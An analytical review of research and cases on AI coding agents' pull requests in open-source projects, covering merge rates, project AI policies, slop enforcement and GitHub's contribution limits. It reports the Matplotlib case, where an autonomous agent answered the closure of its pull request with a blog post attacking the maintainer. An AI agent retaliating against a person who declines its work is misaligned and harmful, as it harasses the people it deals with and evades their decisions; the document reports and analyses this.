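Reviewers waste time when nobody acts on their comments. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) calls this "ghosting" and measures it among rejected agent pull requests that had received human feedback. It gives the rate as 3.8% in one place and 10% in another, so the true figure is unclear. Watanabe and colleagues found that contributors who stopped responding accounted for 2.2% of the rejected Claude Code pull requests.

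These rates are low partly because reviewers seldom gave any feedback for an agent to ignore. The first study also found that projects merged 28.3% of agents' pull requests almost immediately, and many others closed without comment. When agents do ignore feedback, they affect the reviewers who took the most trouble, so even a few such cases could discourage those reviewers from helping the next contributor.

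Agents that do respond to reviewers can get their changes merged. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) combined statistical models with a close reading of 60 pull requests, and found that merging was more likely when reviewers got involved. In the successful cases, reviewers gave concrete feedback and the agent made the changes they asked for. Reviewers presumably also put more effort into changes they already wanted, so their feedback may not have caused all of the difference.

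Devin closes its own pull requests when they go quiet, posting a message that it is doing so "due to inactivity for more than 7 days". In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, inactivity accounted for 32.1% of rejections of Devin's pull requests, compared with 0 to 4% for the other agents. In the study of performance fixes, Devin closed 37 pull requests this way, and no person had written anything on 26 of them.

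This works like a stale bot run by the contributor instead of the project. It keeps the maintainers' list of open pull requests short and spares them an awkward refusal, but it can also remove a useful fix before a volunteer has time to review it. It also makes Devin's merge rate hard to interpret, because the rejections include pull requests that no maintainer had decided on.

### Projects' earlier experience with agents

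A project's past decisions on agents' pull requests strongly predict its next one. For each performance fix, Qi and colleagues calculated the share of earlier agent pull requests that the project had already merged. The results below leave out fixes that were still open.

| Earlier agent pull requests the project had merged | Fixes | Fixes merged |
|---|---|---|
| At most 40% | 165 | 33% |
| Between 40% and about 90% | 521 | 57% |
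| More than about 90% | 255 | 84% |

The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the size of the change, the project's popularity and other differences. Each additional 10 percentage points in the earlier merge rate multiplied the odds of a merge by 1.3. A fix with a 50% chance of being merged in one project would have about a 57% chance in a project whose earlier merge rate was 10 points higher.

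Projects also merged a larger share of an agent's fixes when they had merged more of its pull requests before. They merged 37% of the fixes from an agent they had never dealt with, 51% when they had already merged one to four of its pull requests, and 70% when they had merged at least 20. Maintainers may learn to trust an agent as they get to know it, but the same pattern would appear if some projects had welcomed agents from the start and others never did.

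Suppose half of all projects merge 90% of agents' pull requests, the other half merge 20%, and no maintainer ever changes their mind. Together they merge 55% of the first pull requests they receive. Most of the projects that merged their first one are in the half with the higher merge rate, so as a group they merge 77% of the next ones. The projects that rejected their first one merge only 28% of the next ones. This gap looks like an effect of experience, but it comes entirely from the difference between the two halves.

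Selection like this probably explains much of the real pattern. Projects that had received pull requests from an agent before but merged none accepted 31% of its fixes, slightly less than projects that had never received any, so exposure alone doesn't seem to help. Many of the projects with the highest merge rates were run by people who merged their own agent's work. Among projects that merged more than 91% of agents' other pull requests, 97% of the merged Codex fixes had no review from anyone else.

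To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow the same projects over time. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) comes closest. It divided projects' histories into four quarters and found that agents' merge rates fluctuated without rising steadily. This is some evidence against a strong effect of familiarity, though a project might get more agent pull requests, or harder ones, as its maintainers gain confidence, which could hide the effect.

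Qi and colleagues conclude that whether a fix gets merged is linked to the project's history with agents and not to the features of the fix that they recorded, such as the type of problem and the tests. The content of a fix may still matter. Merged fixes tended to replace old code, while rejected ones more often added new code on top of it. The researchers also gave an AI model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix from the same agent and project, without saying which had been merged. The model picked the merged fix in 33 pairs, so merged and rejected fixes evidently differ in visible ways that the researchers' categories missed.

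### Submissions and merges in 294 popular projects

Even projects that merge few agent pull requests have to deal with the ones they receive. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) tried to measure their combined effect on 294 popular projects listed in a directory for new contributors. They collected about 1.2 million pull requests from 2023 to 2025 and compared the final year with a prediction based on the first two, much as Khatoonabadi and colleagues did for stale bots.

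| Pull requests from | Number, compared with prediction | Merge rate, compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| Repeat contributors | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| One-time contributors | +5.8% | −18.2% |

The merge rate for one-time contributors fell by about 9 percentage points, from roughly 50% to 41%. This is the study's most worrying result, because one-time contributors include newcomers who might have stayed.

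Repeat contributors sent almost all of the extra pull requests, which numbered about 520 a week. One-time contributors sent only 25 of them, or one extra for each project every 12 weeks. One project, Kibana, received 181 more a week in 2025 than in 2024, equal to more than a third of the total excess. Maintainers' complaints may still be justified, because a pull request that looks plausible but doesn't work can take longer to judge than an obviously bad one.

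The study can't show that AI caused these changes, because it didn't identify which pull requests involved AI and, like the stale bot study, has no comparison group. It also excluded accounts whose names marked them as bots, such as Devin's. The researchers checked their method by pretending that the change had come in January 2024. They found no false effect for pull requests, which makes the results for 2025 more believable, but they found false effects for issues, so their results for issues are unreliable.

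The merge rates are also hard to reconcile. If the rate fell by 3.5% for repeat contributors and 18.2% for one-time contributors, it should have fallen by more than 3% overall, but the study reports 1.1%. The researchers made a separate prediction for each group, and those predictions are evidently inconsistent with the overall figure. The decline for one-time contributors is probably too large to be an artefact, but its exact size is uncertain.

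*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found a similar pattern in projects that had adopted AI tools. The average number of pull requests opened rose from 5.1 to 6.3, while the number merged fell from 4.1 to 3.9. The projects' automated tests failed about as often as before, so the extra pull requests brought no obvious decline in code quality.

### Whether newer models changed the picture

Agents' merge rates didn't rise steadily during 2025, even though their makers kept releasing better models. In the study of performance fixes, the monthly rate stayed between 53% and 69% from May to October. It had been close to zero earlier in the year, when nearly all the fixes came from Devin, so the jump in May may reflect only the arrival of other agents.

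Human review of agents' work did become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the merged agent pull requests in their sample had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to 14%, the share for people's pull requests. Maintainers may have become more careful, or agents may have spread from enthusiasts who merged their own work to teams that review everything.

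Agarwal and colleagues warn that such results can depend on how researchers define a review. In 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who reviewed the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if those reviews count as independent, and less if they don't. Another study they cite found that individual reviewers commented less and approved more as they got used to agents.

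By late 2026, reviewers seemed to be giving agents and people similar kinds of advice. Farrag counted how often review comments written up to the end of September 2026 pointed to existing code outside the change, such as a function the contributor could have reused. In agents' pull requests, 6.5% of comments did this. Such comments were more common in larger projects, and much the same was true of comments on people's work.

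Nobody seems to have published merge rates for agents that use the models of late 2026. Better models should write more patches that deserve merging, but the number of agents' pull requests also rose steeply during 2026. The merge rate could fall even as the number of good patches rises, particularly if reviewers run out of time. Researchers who repeat these studies should report separate rates for strangers, previous contributors and people who merge their own agent's work, because a change in the mix of these groups could change the overall rate even if each group's rate stayed the same.

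## Written rules on AI contributions and how maintainers enforce them

Merge records rarely show whether maintainers rejected an agent's pull request because of the code or because they didn't want AI-written work at all. Some projects now state their position in writing. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched 2,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub for rules on AI contributions and found them in 245, about one in eight. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organizations, such as the Linux kernel, and classified all 281 by hand.

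### What the policies allow

Of these projects' policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Permission usually comes with conditions. In 67.3% of the policies, maintainers require a high level of human involvement, which typically means that the contributor must understand, test and be able to explain the change. In 48.8% they require disclosure, and in 43.4% they hold the human contributor accountable for the result.

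| Use of AI in | Permitted or encouraged | Forbidden | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code contributions | 83.3% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Conversation, such as comments and replies to reviewers | 14.6% | 27.8% | 57.7% |
| Reports of issues, bugs and security problems | 16.7% | 14.6% | 68.7% |

A project can accept AI-written code and still reject AI agents. Requiring a person to understand every change in effect excludes unsupervised agents, and Hora and colleagues also counted 26 explicit bans on fully autonomous agents. Only three policies allow low human involvement. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, directly tell agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. This works only if the agent reads and obeys these instructions.

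The share of projects that ban AI depends heavily on how researchers find the policies. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) studied 209 projects drawn from an earlier survey of popular projects and a list that volunteers had compiled. On the volunteers' list, 36% of projects prohibited AI. The 14.9% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of bans among popular GitHub projects that have a policy, but not across open source as a whole.

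Robles and German also recorded why 42 of the projects they studied banned AI. The most common reasons were the burden of reviewing (34 projects), code quality (33) and copyright (24). Fifteen projects doubted that contributors could legally certify AI-written code as their own, 15 worried about trust within the community, and 14 wanted contributors to learn by doing the work. Eight raised ethical objections, for example to the energy that AI uses, and three mentioned security. Better models would weaken the objection about quality and might lighten the burden of reviewing, but they wouldn't settle the copyright question or help newcomers learn by doing the work, so some of these projects would probably keep their bans however good agents became.

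### Why more projects ban AI from conversation than from code

In Hora and colleagues' survey, 78 policies forbid AI in comments, reviews and other discussion, while 42 forbid it in code, so at least 36 projects ban AI from discussion but not from code. These totals understate the difference, because most policies don't mention discussion. Among those that do, about two-thirds forbid AI, compared with 15% of those that mention code.

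Maintainers find out whether a contributor understands a change through conversation. If a reviewer asks why a function works the way it does and the contributor pastes in a chatbot's answer, the reviewer learns only that the chatbot can explain the code. Of the 34 projects that Robles and German classed as regulating AI without banning it, 14 raised concerns about losing this contact between people. The media server project Jellyfin accepts AI-assisted code on conditions but prohibits language model output in any direct communication, including pull request descriptions.

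Text is also harder to check than code. NumPy, SciPy and five other projects allow disclosed AI code but prohibit AI-written issue descriptions. Robles and German explain that tests can catch a bad patch, but a report of a bug that doesn't exist looks like a real one until somebody spends time trying to reproduce it. This argument is getting weaker, because an agent can now attach a test that demonstrates the bug. But a reviewer couldn't tell from the test whether the contributor understands the problem, so projects may still ban AI in conversation after they start allowing AI-written bug reports.

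Such bans are hardest on people who struggle to write in English. Directus, a data-management project, by contrast lets contributors use AI to draft, refine or translate what they write. Maintainers who enforce the rules also have to guess whether AI wrote something. Those of the database DuckDB reserve the right to hide comments that they believe AI wrote. This puts people who naturally write like a chatbot at risk, as on Wikipedia.

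### What the Linux kernel, Deno and Requests want to know

Projects that require disclosure disagree about its purpose. The Linux kernel's developers want a lasting record of how AI's role in their work is changing, so they ask contributors to credit AI help with an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message, which stays in the project's history. Hora and colleagues report that the developers recently stopped requiring the model's name, to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies".

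The maintainers of Deno, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, want contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request description, where reviewers will see it. They promise no penalty for using AI but reject pull requests that they suspect of undisclosed use. This addresses the disclosure dilemma by making it less risky to disclose AI use and more risky to hide it. But maintainers can reject a pull request on suspicion alone, and people who wrote every line themselves would find it hard to prove that they did.

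Requests, a Python library for fetching data from the web, has almost the opposite rule. Contributors may use AI, but they must delete any line that credits it as a co-author and "take full ownership of every line". The maintainers apparently care more about having a person who answers for the code than about which tool wrote it.

Claude Code adds a co-author line by default, so the same commit could follow one project's rules and break another's. In a project that forbids these lines, such as Requests, a missing line can mean that the contributor obeyed the rules. Studies that search for such lines will therefore count some agents' work as human.

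The disclosure rules vary just as much. The policies name a place for disclosure 105 times, and that place is the pull request description in 65% of cases and the commit message in 27%. Many maintainers ask for disclosure only when AI did a "significant" part of the work, but don't define the word. Godot, a game engine, is an exception because its maintainers presume that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial. The maintainers of Kornia, a computer-vision library, ask contributors to choose among "human-written", "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated", and promise not to punish anyone for choosing wrongly between the last two.

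It isn't clear how many people follow these rules. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) found 1,292 explicit mentions of AI use in only 156 of more than 250,000 projects, but that was before most policies existed. Hora and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 385 policies by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, which found more disclosure after projects adopted a policy, though we can't tell from that increase how much AI use remains hidden. Developers also have reasons to disclose selectively, since *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) found that they use attribution as strategic communication, not just for transparency.

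### How the rules have changed

Voluntary rules can become mandatory as they spread. The Apache Software Foundation recommended a "Generated-by" label in June 2023. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) reports that OpenInfra, a foundation for infrastructure software, later adopted the label, then in 2025 made it mandatory and added "Assisted-By" for lighter AI use.

Most policies are much newer. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 of which maintainers had created in 2026. By August they had already revised about half. In 31 cases they recorded a clear reason for writing or changing the policy:

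- to tighten quality controls (8)
- to improve disclosure rules (7)
- to make a person answer for the work (5)
- to make the policy easier to find (5)
- to restrict AI use (3)
- to cover new activities, such as AI-written reviews (3)

One maintainer described a revision as "gate contributions on evidence, not permission". This is probably a sound approach, because evidence that a patch works is easier to check than a claim about who wrote it.

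The share of permissive policies rose from 78% in an earlier survey, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, to 83.3% in a later one by Hora and colleagues, but the rise could come entirely from differences in which projects the surveys covered and how they categorised policies. The earlier survey counted policies that discouraged AI, such as Mastodon's statement that it generally didn't encourage AI-assisted contributions, while the later one counted only those that forbade it. Hora and colleagues cite the rise as the reason they see no early trend towards restriction.

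Some projects have loosened their rules on AI contributions, and others have tightened them. NetBox, a network-management tool, removed its ban on AI-generated pull requests and wrote instructions for coding agents instead. The search engine Meilisearch only required contributors to disclose AI use when Hora and colleagues collected its policy in August 2026. By 11 November its maintainers were refusing all AI-generated content from outsiders, according to the online catalogue Open Source Says No.

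### Which pull requests maintainers call slop

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, by Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, examines enforcement. They searched 10,000 popular, mature projects for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or a label, which maintainers often add when they reject a pull request. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects. The number rose from 62 in January 2026 to more than 320 a month between May and July.

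Of these pull requests, 97.9% were closed without merging, half of them within about six and a half hours. The high closure rate is unsurprising because maintainers had already called these pull requests slop. Only 13.9% disclosed AI use at the start, but this figure doesn't measure compliance with disclosure rules, because the sample includes projects that may not require disclosure and leaves out disclosed work that maintainers liked.

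The flagged pull requests were typically small, with medians of one commit, two changed files and 37 changed lines. Two-thirds were linked to an issue. A size limit, or a rule that every pull request must address an existing issue, would have let most of them through.

Raskin and colleagues then sorted the reasons maintainers gave into 24 types, ranging from facts that anyone can check to personal judgement. A pull request could have more than one reason. The table shows the most common types and two others that help interpret them.

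| Maintainer's reason for flagging or closing | All 76 projects | Without the two largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 439 | 100 |
| It broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| The changes made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| It looked AI-generated, with no other reason | 117 | 79 |
| The change had no value | 92 | 73 |
| It broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| The sender's profile | 82 | 68 |
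| It duplicated another open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| The fix didn't solve the problem | 64 | 56 |
| The software failed to build or failed its checks | 42 | 40 |
| Opposition to AI on principle | 9 | 6 |

Maintainers most commonly gave no reason. This happened in 439 of the flagged pull requests, about a quarter of the total, although the researchers write that it was most of them. Transformers, Hugging Face's library of AI models, and Click, a Python tool for building command-line programs, account for 77% of these unexplained cases. They supplied 454 and 291 of the flagged pull requests, which together make up 42% of the sample. In the other 74 projects, maintainers gave no reason for only about one in ten flagged pull requests.

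Transformers welcomes AI-assisted contributions under its policy if people coordinate and check them, but one of its maintainers turned away a first-time contributor for using AI. Click's maintainers rejected a pull request, saying the project doesn't allow generative AI at all. A project can therefore flag a lot of slop whether it welcomes or bans AI, and the number of contributions flagged also depends on how consistently its maintainers apply the label.

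Contributors can act on some of these reasons, for example by adding missing tests, but if the only objection is that a patch "looks AI", they can do little except deny it. Few maintainers said they opposed AI on principle. Raskin and colleagues point out that some may have preferred to cite a more acceptable reason, but the many complaints about pointless, duplicated or untested changes suggest that maintainers usually objected to the work itself.

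The study can't show how much slop there is, because it misses maintainers who close such pull requests silently or call them something else. Its count of 76 projects is therefore a minimum. The sample also contains no accepted AI-assisted pull requests, so it can't show what share of AI work maintainers consider slop. Some of the flagged work may have come from inexperienced people who hadn't used AI.

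### GitHub's limits and checks on the sender

People still do most of the enforcement. Maintainers closed 90.0% of the flagged pull requests, the senders closed 4.1%, and bots closed 5.9%, or 10.2% when Transformers and Click are excluded. In 2026, GitHub gave maintainers new ways to stop unwanted work before they have to look at it.

In February, GitHub began letting maintainers turn off pull requests entirely or accept them only from collaborators, who have write access (Visual Studio Magazine, *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues*, 2026). In June, it added a cap on each outsider's open pull requests. At the end of that month, it announced that maintainers could also restrict issue creation to collaborators (GitHub, *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). Since August, an organization has been able to set one pull request cap for all its projects (GitHub,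 *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

A project can set the cap on open pull requests per user anywhere from 1 to 1,000. A maintainer of GRASS, a mapping program, chose 20. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) explained to the project's committee that this was meant to guard against being "stormed by a single user" without bothering regular collaborators. A cap that high affects only extreme cases. Even a low one would have stopped few of the pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample, because the 1,074 people who sent them averaged 1.7 each, at least half sent only one, and maintainers usually closed them before the sender opened more. Caps are better suited to the problem that Mike McQuaid of Homebrew described to GitHub, in which enthusiastic users submit many pull requests that need nearly identical reviews.

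Other filters check the sender's history. Transformers automatically flags pull requests from new GitHub accounts and from accounts that have copied unusually many projects within 24 hours. Among the flagged pull requests, bots gave the sender's profile as the reason in only 12, all in Transformers, while maintainers gave it in 82. GitHub plans a similar check for its cap, which people could exceed automatically if they had an older account, belonged to the organization or had a previous pull request merged in the project.

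A history of merged work is better evidence than an account's age, because it reflects what a maintainer thought of the person's code, whereas anyone planning to send slop can open an account and wait. But newcomers to a project don't have that history yet. The maintainers of Requests instead judge behaviour, and permanently ban accounts that act like bots, for example by sending pull requests in bulk, "whether they belong to a human or not".

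### Vitest's three-day timer

The maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool for JavaScript, use a timer like the stale bot's. If they think AI generated a pull request or issue with no human involvement, they label it "maybe automated". It closes automatically after three days unless a real person responds.

Vitest's timer, unlike the stale bot's, starts only after a maintainer has looked at the item and in effect asked a question, so the contributor clearly has to act next. The label also identifies the problem, which a stale warning usually doesn't.

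Vitest's three-day deadline is less than half the notice that the stale bot gives by default, so a volunteer who is briefly away could easily miss it. The label may also offend someone who wrote the patch without AI. An agent can write a reply that sounds human, so the rule mainly catches agents whose operators aren't paying attention. The rule would still spare reviewers some of the pull requests whose senders never answer. Nobody seems to have published how many people respond to the label or how often it is wrong.

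### Whether filtering by sender harms newcomers

Critics argue that filters save maintainers time now but lose projects future contributors. Afroz and colleagues call this a "rigidity trap". A project restricts contributions to cope with the volume of submissions, seems stable for a while, and later finds that nobody has arrived to replace the maintainers who leave. In their survey of 229 open-source practitioners, 71% said they would be likely to close submissions with obvious warning signs without reviewing them. Fewer (58%) would flag risky submissions by signs such as account age, and 39% would require verified identity or an endorsement from a trusted member.

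How much a filter affects newcomers depends on its design. A cap on open pull requests rarely affects them, since first-time contributors seldom have several open in one project. A check on account age mostly affects people who are new to GitHub, and restricting pull requests to collaborators shuts out every outsider. PocketBase, a database project, imposed this restriction because of AI spam but invited outsiders to open an issue or discussion with a link to their code. A project that also restricts issues removes one of those options.

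Maintainers reply that allowing AI contributions harms newcomers too. Zig, a programming language whose developers ban AI entirely, treats the review of a first pull request as an investment in someone who may become a regular contributor. Reviewing an agent's patch brings no such return and leaves less time for people who want to learn. AI users also take the easy tasks that projects set aside for beginners. A mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues complained of people "monopolizing the simplest 'good first issues'". Six of the projects in Robles and German's study, including the compiler project LLVM and the browser Firefox, reserve such issues for newcomers, and LLVM forbids using AI on them. Such a rule filters contributions by task instead of by sender and gives newcomers an advantage.

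Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, told GitHub that its cap "helped us want to review pull requests again", and McQuaid said it let Homebrew keep accepting outside contributions. GitHub published both comments to promote the feature, and neither included figures on how newcomers fared.

The measurements don't show whether enforcement harms well-meaning newcomers. The merge rate for one-time contributors fell 18% below its predicted level in 2025, but GitHub's new controls can't explain that fall because they were introduced in 2026. Only 4.1% of the senders in Raskin and colleagues' study protested when maintainers flagged or closed their work, which the researchers take as some reassurance that maintainers seldom misjudged it. This is weak evidence, because a newcomer wrongly accused of sending slop may leave without protesting. On Wikipedia, well-meaning newcomers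 were less likely to stay when an editor had used a fast tool to reject their work. That makes the concern plausible, though the study couldn't establish the cause.

A filter that asks contributors a question may lose fewer good patches than one that closes their pull requests. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests a month from new accounts, and 10 of them deserve merging. Closing them all unread saves 100 reviews but loses all 10 good patches and perhaps some future maintainers. If the project instead asks each contributor to explain the change, and 9 of the 10 with good patches and 20 of the other 90 reply, maintainers have 29 pull requests to review and lose one good patch. In Afroz and colleagues' survey, 67% of respondents said they would be likely to require contributors to show that they understood their work, and fewer said they would be likely to flag accounts for being new.

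Researchers could test the effect of account-age checks directly. If a project holds back accounts less than 30 days old, for example, people with 29-day-old accounts should otherwise be much like people with 31-day-old accounts. Researchers could compare how many people in each group get a change merged and how many return with another. The difference would show how much the filter hinders newcomers, unless people learn the threshold and wait until they pass it.

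## Maintainers' accounts of working with AI contributors

Developers have used forum posts, blogs and a group discussion to describe what it is like to deal with AI contributions, while policies show only what a project will accept. The developers' accounts explain people's reasons better than merge records do, but they come only from those who chose to speak up.

### Reviewers' attention as a shared resource

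In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from 12 Reddit threads and three pages of search results on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They found the posts in September 2025 by searching for the phrase "AI slop". Claude Code sorted the posts into 15 themes, and one of the researchers then checked every label and changed 234.

The most common theme, in 256 posts, was the pressure that leads people to produce slop, such as cost-cutting or wanting to look busy on GitHub when applying for jobs. People who complained about reviewing mostly objected to the imbalance of effort. One team had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day. Another reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code".

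The search could only find people who already used the term "slop", and the researchers dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully. They don't claim the themes are equally common among developers in general. Many of the posts they quote also describe workplaces, where paid reviewers can't refuse a colleague's code as easily as a volunteer can close a stranger's pull request.

In a second paper, *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026), the same researchers argue that reviewers' attention is a commons, like a pasture that several herders share. Each herder gains from adding another cow, but overgrazing harms them all. In the same way, a contributor gains from each patch that an AI produces in minutes, but a reviewer has to spend time on it.

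More accurate AI doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In October 2026, Stenberg reported that invented security reports had largely disappeared from curl, but the project still received many accurate AI-assisted ones, often hundreds of lines long. On the Linux kernel's security list, different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

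The comparison with a pasture is imperfect because a good patch improves the project, while an extra cow only uses up grass. Maintainers can also restrict who contributes. Baltes and colleagues accept that overuse isn't inevitable, and they base their proposals on Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that protected shared resources through their own rules. They suggest that projects specify what evidence a contribution needs before anyone reviews it, return incomplete work, and restrict people who repeatedly break the rules.

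The evidence requirement is the most promising of these because it works on a first contribution. Restricting repeat offenders would miss the many senders who submit slop only once, as in Raskin and colleagues' study.

### The Matplotlib case

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. By February 2026, its volunteer maintainers were receiving more low-quality work from coding agents. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, explains in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that they required every new piece of code to involve a human who could show that they understood the change.

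Shambaugh had found a way to make part of the library slightly faster. Writing it up as a "good first issue" for new programmers and measuring the improvement took him longer than making the change would have. An account named crabby-rathbun, also known as MJ Rathbun, then submitted a pull request with the change. The account's website identified it as an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. On 11 February, Shambaugh closed the pull request because the issue was meant for human contributors.

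The agent responded with a link to a post on its blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In about 1,100 words, it accused Shambaugh of prejudice and attacked him personally. According to Mossdorf in *WTF*, the agent complained that its 36% speed improvement was unwelcome while a 25% improvement by Shambaugh was fine.

Shambaugh replied on the pull request that this was an inappropriate response to having it closed, and that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible for its conduct. He would normally have banned the account immediately but held off to see what happened. A day after the attack, the agent published an apology admitting it had "crossed a line", but it left the attack online and kept submitting changes to other projects.

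The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the agent as a "social experiment". According to the statement Shambaugh published, the operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, submit fixes and blog about its work. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

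The operator also shared the file of plain-English instructions that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down." The agent could edit this file itself, so it isn't clear who wrote each line. The file contained no instructions to harm anyone.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. GitHub's records show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and Shambaugh found that it published the attack eight hours into that period. This pattern suggests that software was doing the work, but the operator could still have sent it an instruction. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought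 an OpenClaw agent might do this unprompted, but pointed out that telling one to do it would be trivial.

How to prevent such attacks depends on whether the agent acted alone. If it did, its operator could have stopped this one by reviewing its posts, and the makers of such software could require that review. If the operator ordered the attack, the community would need a way to identify the operator, which it still lacks.

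### Why Matplotlib refused the patch

In the blog post, the agent treated the refusal as a judgement about who had written the code. The maintainers closed the pull request for two reasons, the purpose of beginner tasks and accountability, and a more capable agent wouldn't overcome either.

Shambaugh closed the pull request for reasons unrelated to code quality. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to merge. One of Shambaugh's readers, John, objected that a human newcomer would have wasted their effort too, and that rejecting the patch on performance grounds would have avoided the quarrel. His criticism of the choice of task is fair, but the maintainers hadn't yet found those performance problems when Shambaugh closed the pull request, and a newcomer would have learned something from the review.

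The task existed to teach a newcomer how to contribute. Shambaugh could have made the change in less time than it took to describe it, so the project had little to gain from an agent doing it. A better agent would make this problem worse by completing beginner tasks before people could get to them.

Accountability depends more on the operator than on the agent. Matplotlib required a person who understood the code and could discuss it, but this operator had told the agent to handle replies by itself. The contribution could have met the requirement if the operator had read the patch, tested it and answered the reviewers.

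The case also showed that an agent may publish an article attacking a maintainer who refuses its contribution. Researchers studying rule-based bots had no reason to consider this risk, because maintainers don't expect Dependabot to write about them when they close its pull requests. Shambaugh spent hours that day drafting a public response. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published AI-invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh and had to withdraw the article. A few weeks later, TomWikiAssist also used a blog to complain about the people who had dealt with it on Wikipedia.

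### What one case can show

The Matplotlib case shows how the routine closure of a pull request can lead to a personal attack. The agent had a blog, permission to post without review and instructions not to back down, and it could research the maintainer online. A project can act on this without knowing how common such attacks are, for example by requiring agents to name a responsible person before anyone reviews their work.

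One case can't show how often this happens. Shambaugh had the time and knowledge to publicize what had happened, but other maintainers may have closed the page and told no one. In November 2026, nine months later, Matias (2026), who studies online communities, was still asking whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment. He expected such cases to become more common. Willison mentions a milder incident from December 2025, when agents in an experiment called AI Village sent time-wasting "acts of kindness" to prominent open-source developers.

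Even a very low rate of attacks on maintainers could affect many people. Agents drafted about 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026. If one in a million led to an attack, there would be about 110 attacks a month, but a researcher who read 10,000 agent pull requests would probably find none.

### When AI contributions became useful

Miguel de Icaza has had a much better experience with SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs, which let people type commands to a computer. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. The first AI-written fixes he saw, in other people's copies of the project, hid symptoms without solving the problems. In one copy, somebody had apparently set an agent to fix every open issue, and none of its fixes was worth merging.

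Over the past year, the fixes have improved enough to give him a useful start. Users used to send bug reports, and he fixed the bugs if he had a free evening. Now they send detailed pull requests. He values these partly because each comes from someone who ran into a real problem while using the library, which is better evidence of what needs fixing than his own wish list.

Many of the patches still need work. Before reading one closely, de Icaza has Claude and ChatGPT review it, and he reports that they often find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. He passes the findings on to the contributor. If the contributor has disappeared and the bug is important, he finishes the patch himself. AI has made this easy enough that he can rescue pull requests a stale bot would eventually close.

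De Icaza's account is one maintainer's impression, without merge rates or a record of hours spent. SwiftTerm also has advantages over other projects. Its contributors tend to be developers who depend on it, while a famous library such as Matplotlib attracts agents looking for something to fix. De Icaza knows the code well enough to recognize a bad suggestion from an AI reviewer, and he pays for the reviews. He acknowledges that this would be harder for a large project whose few core maintainers are already overstretched.

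De Icaza and Shambaugh disagree less than their experiences suggest. Like Shambaugh, de Icaza wants a person who understands the problem, has tested the fix and can discuss it. He complains about "Promptsplainers", who paste a maintainer's objections into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces. But he judges a contribution mainly by whether it helps SwiftTerm's users, while Matplotlib had reserved its task to help a newcomer. An AI-written patch can help users without helping a newcomer.

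### What maintainers miss about people

At EuroPython 2026, 15 maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects discussed AI tools for more than two hours. The organizers, from the scientific software group pyOpenSci, expected to hear mainly about the time spent reviewing. Wasser (2026) reports in *When the Human Disappears* that the maintainers kept returning to the loss of human contact. Many had enjoyed helping someone turn a bug report into a first accepted change, and this was part of why they kept volunteering.

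Not knowing whether a contributor is a person or an AI agent can spoil a collaboration even when the contributor is human. One maintainer suspected a contributor of being an agent and then learned that it was a person. Another maintainer rewrote small fixes from bots instead of merging them, to avoid giving an agent credit. The fixes were apparently good enough to copy, so accurate code doesn't remove every objection.

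The discussion involved only fifteen people at a conference, and people who travel to meet other developers probably value human contact more than most. Some refused to use AI, others had embraced it, and some had left the technology industry because of the strain. The discussion is good evidence that some maintainers volunteer partly for companionship, but it can't show how many would quit without it.

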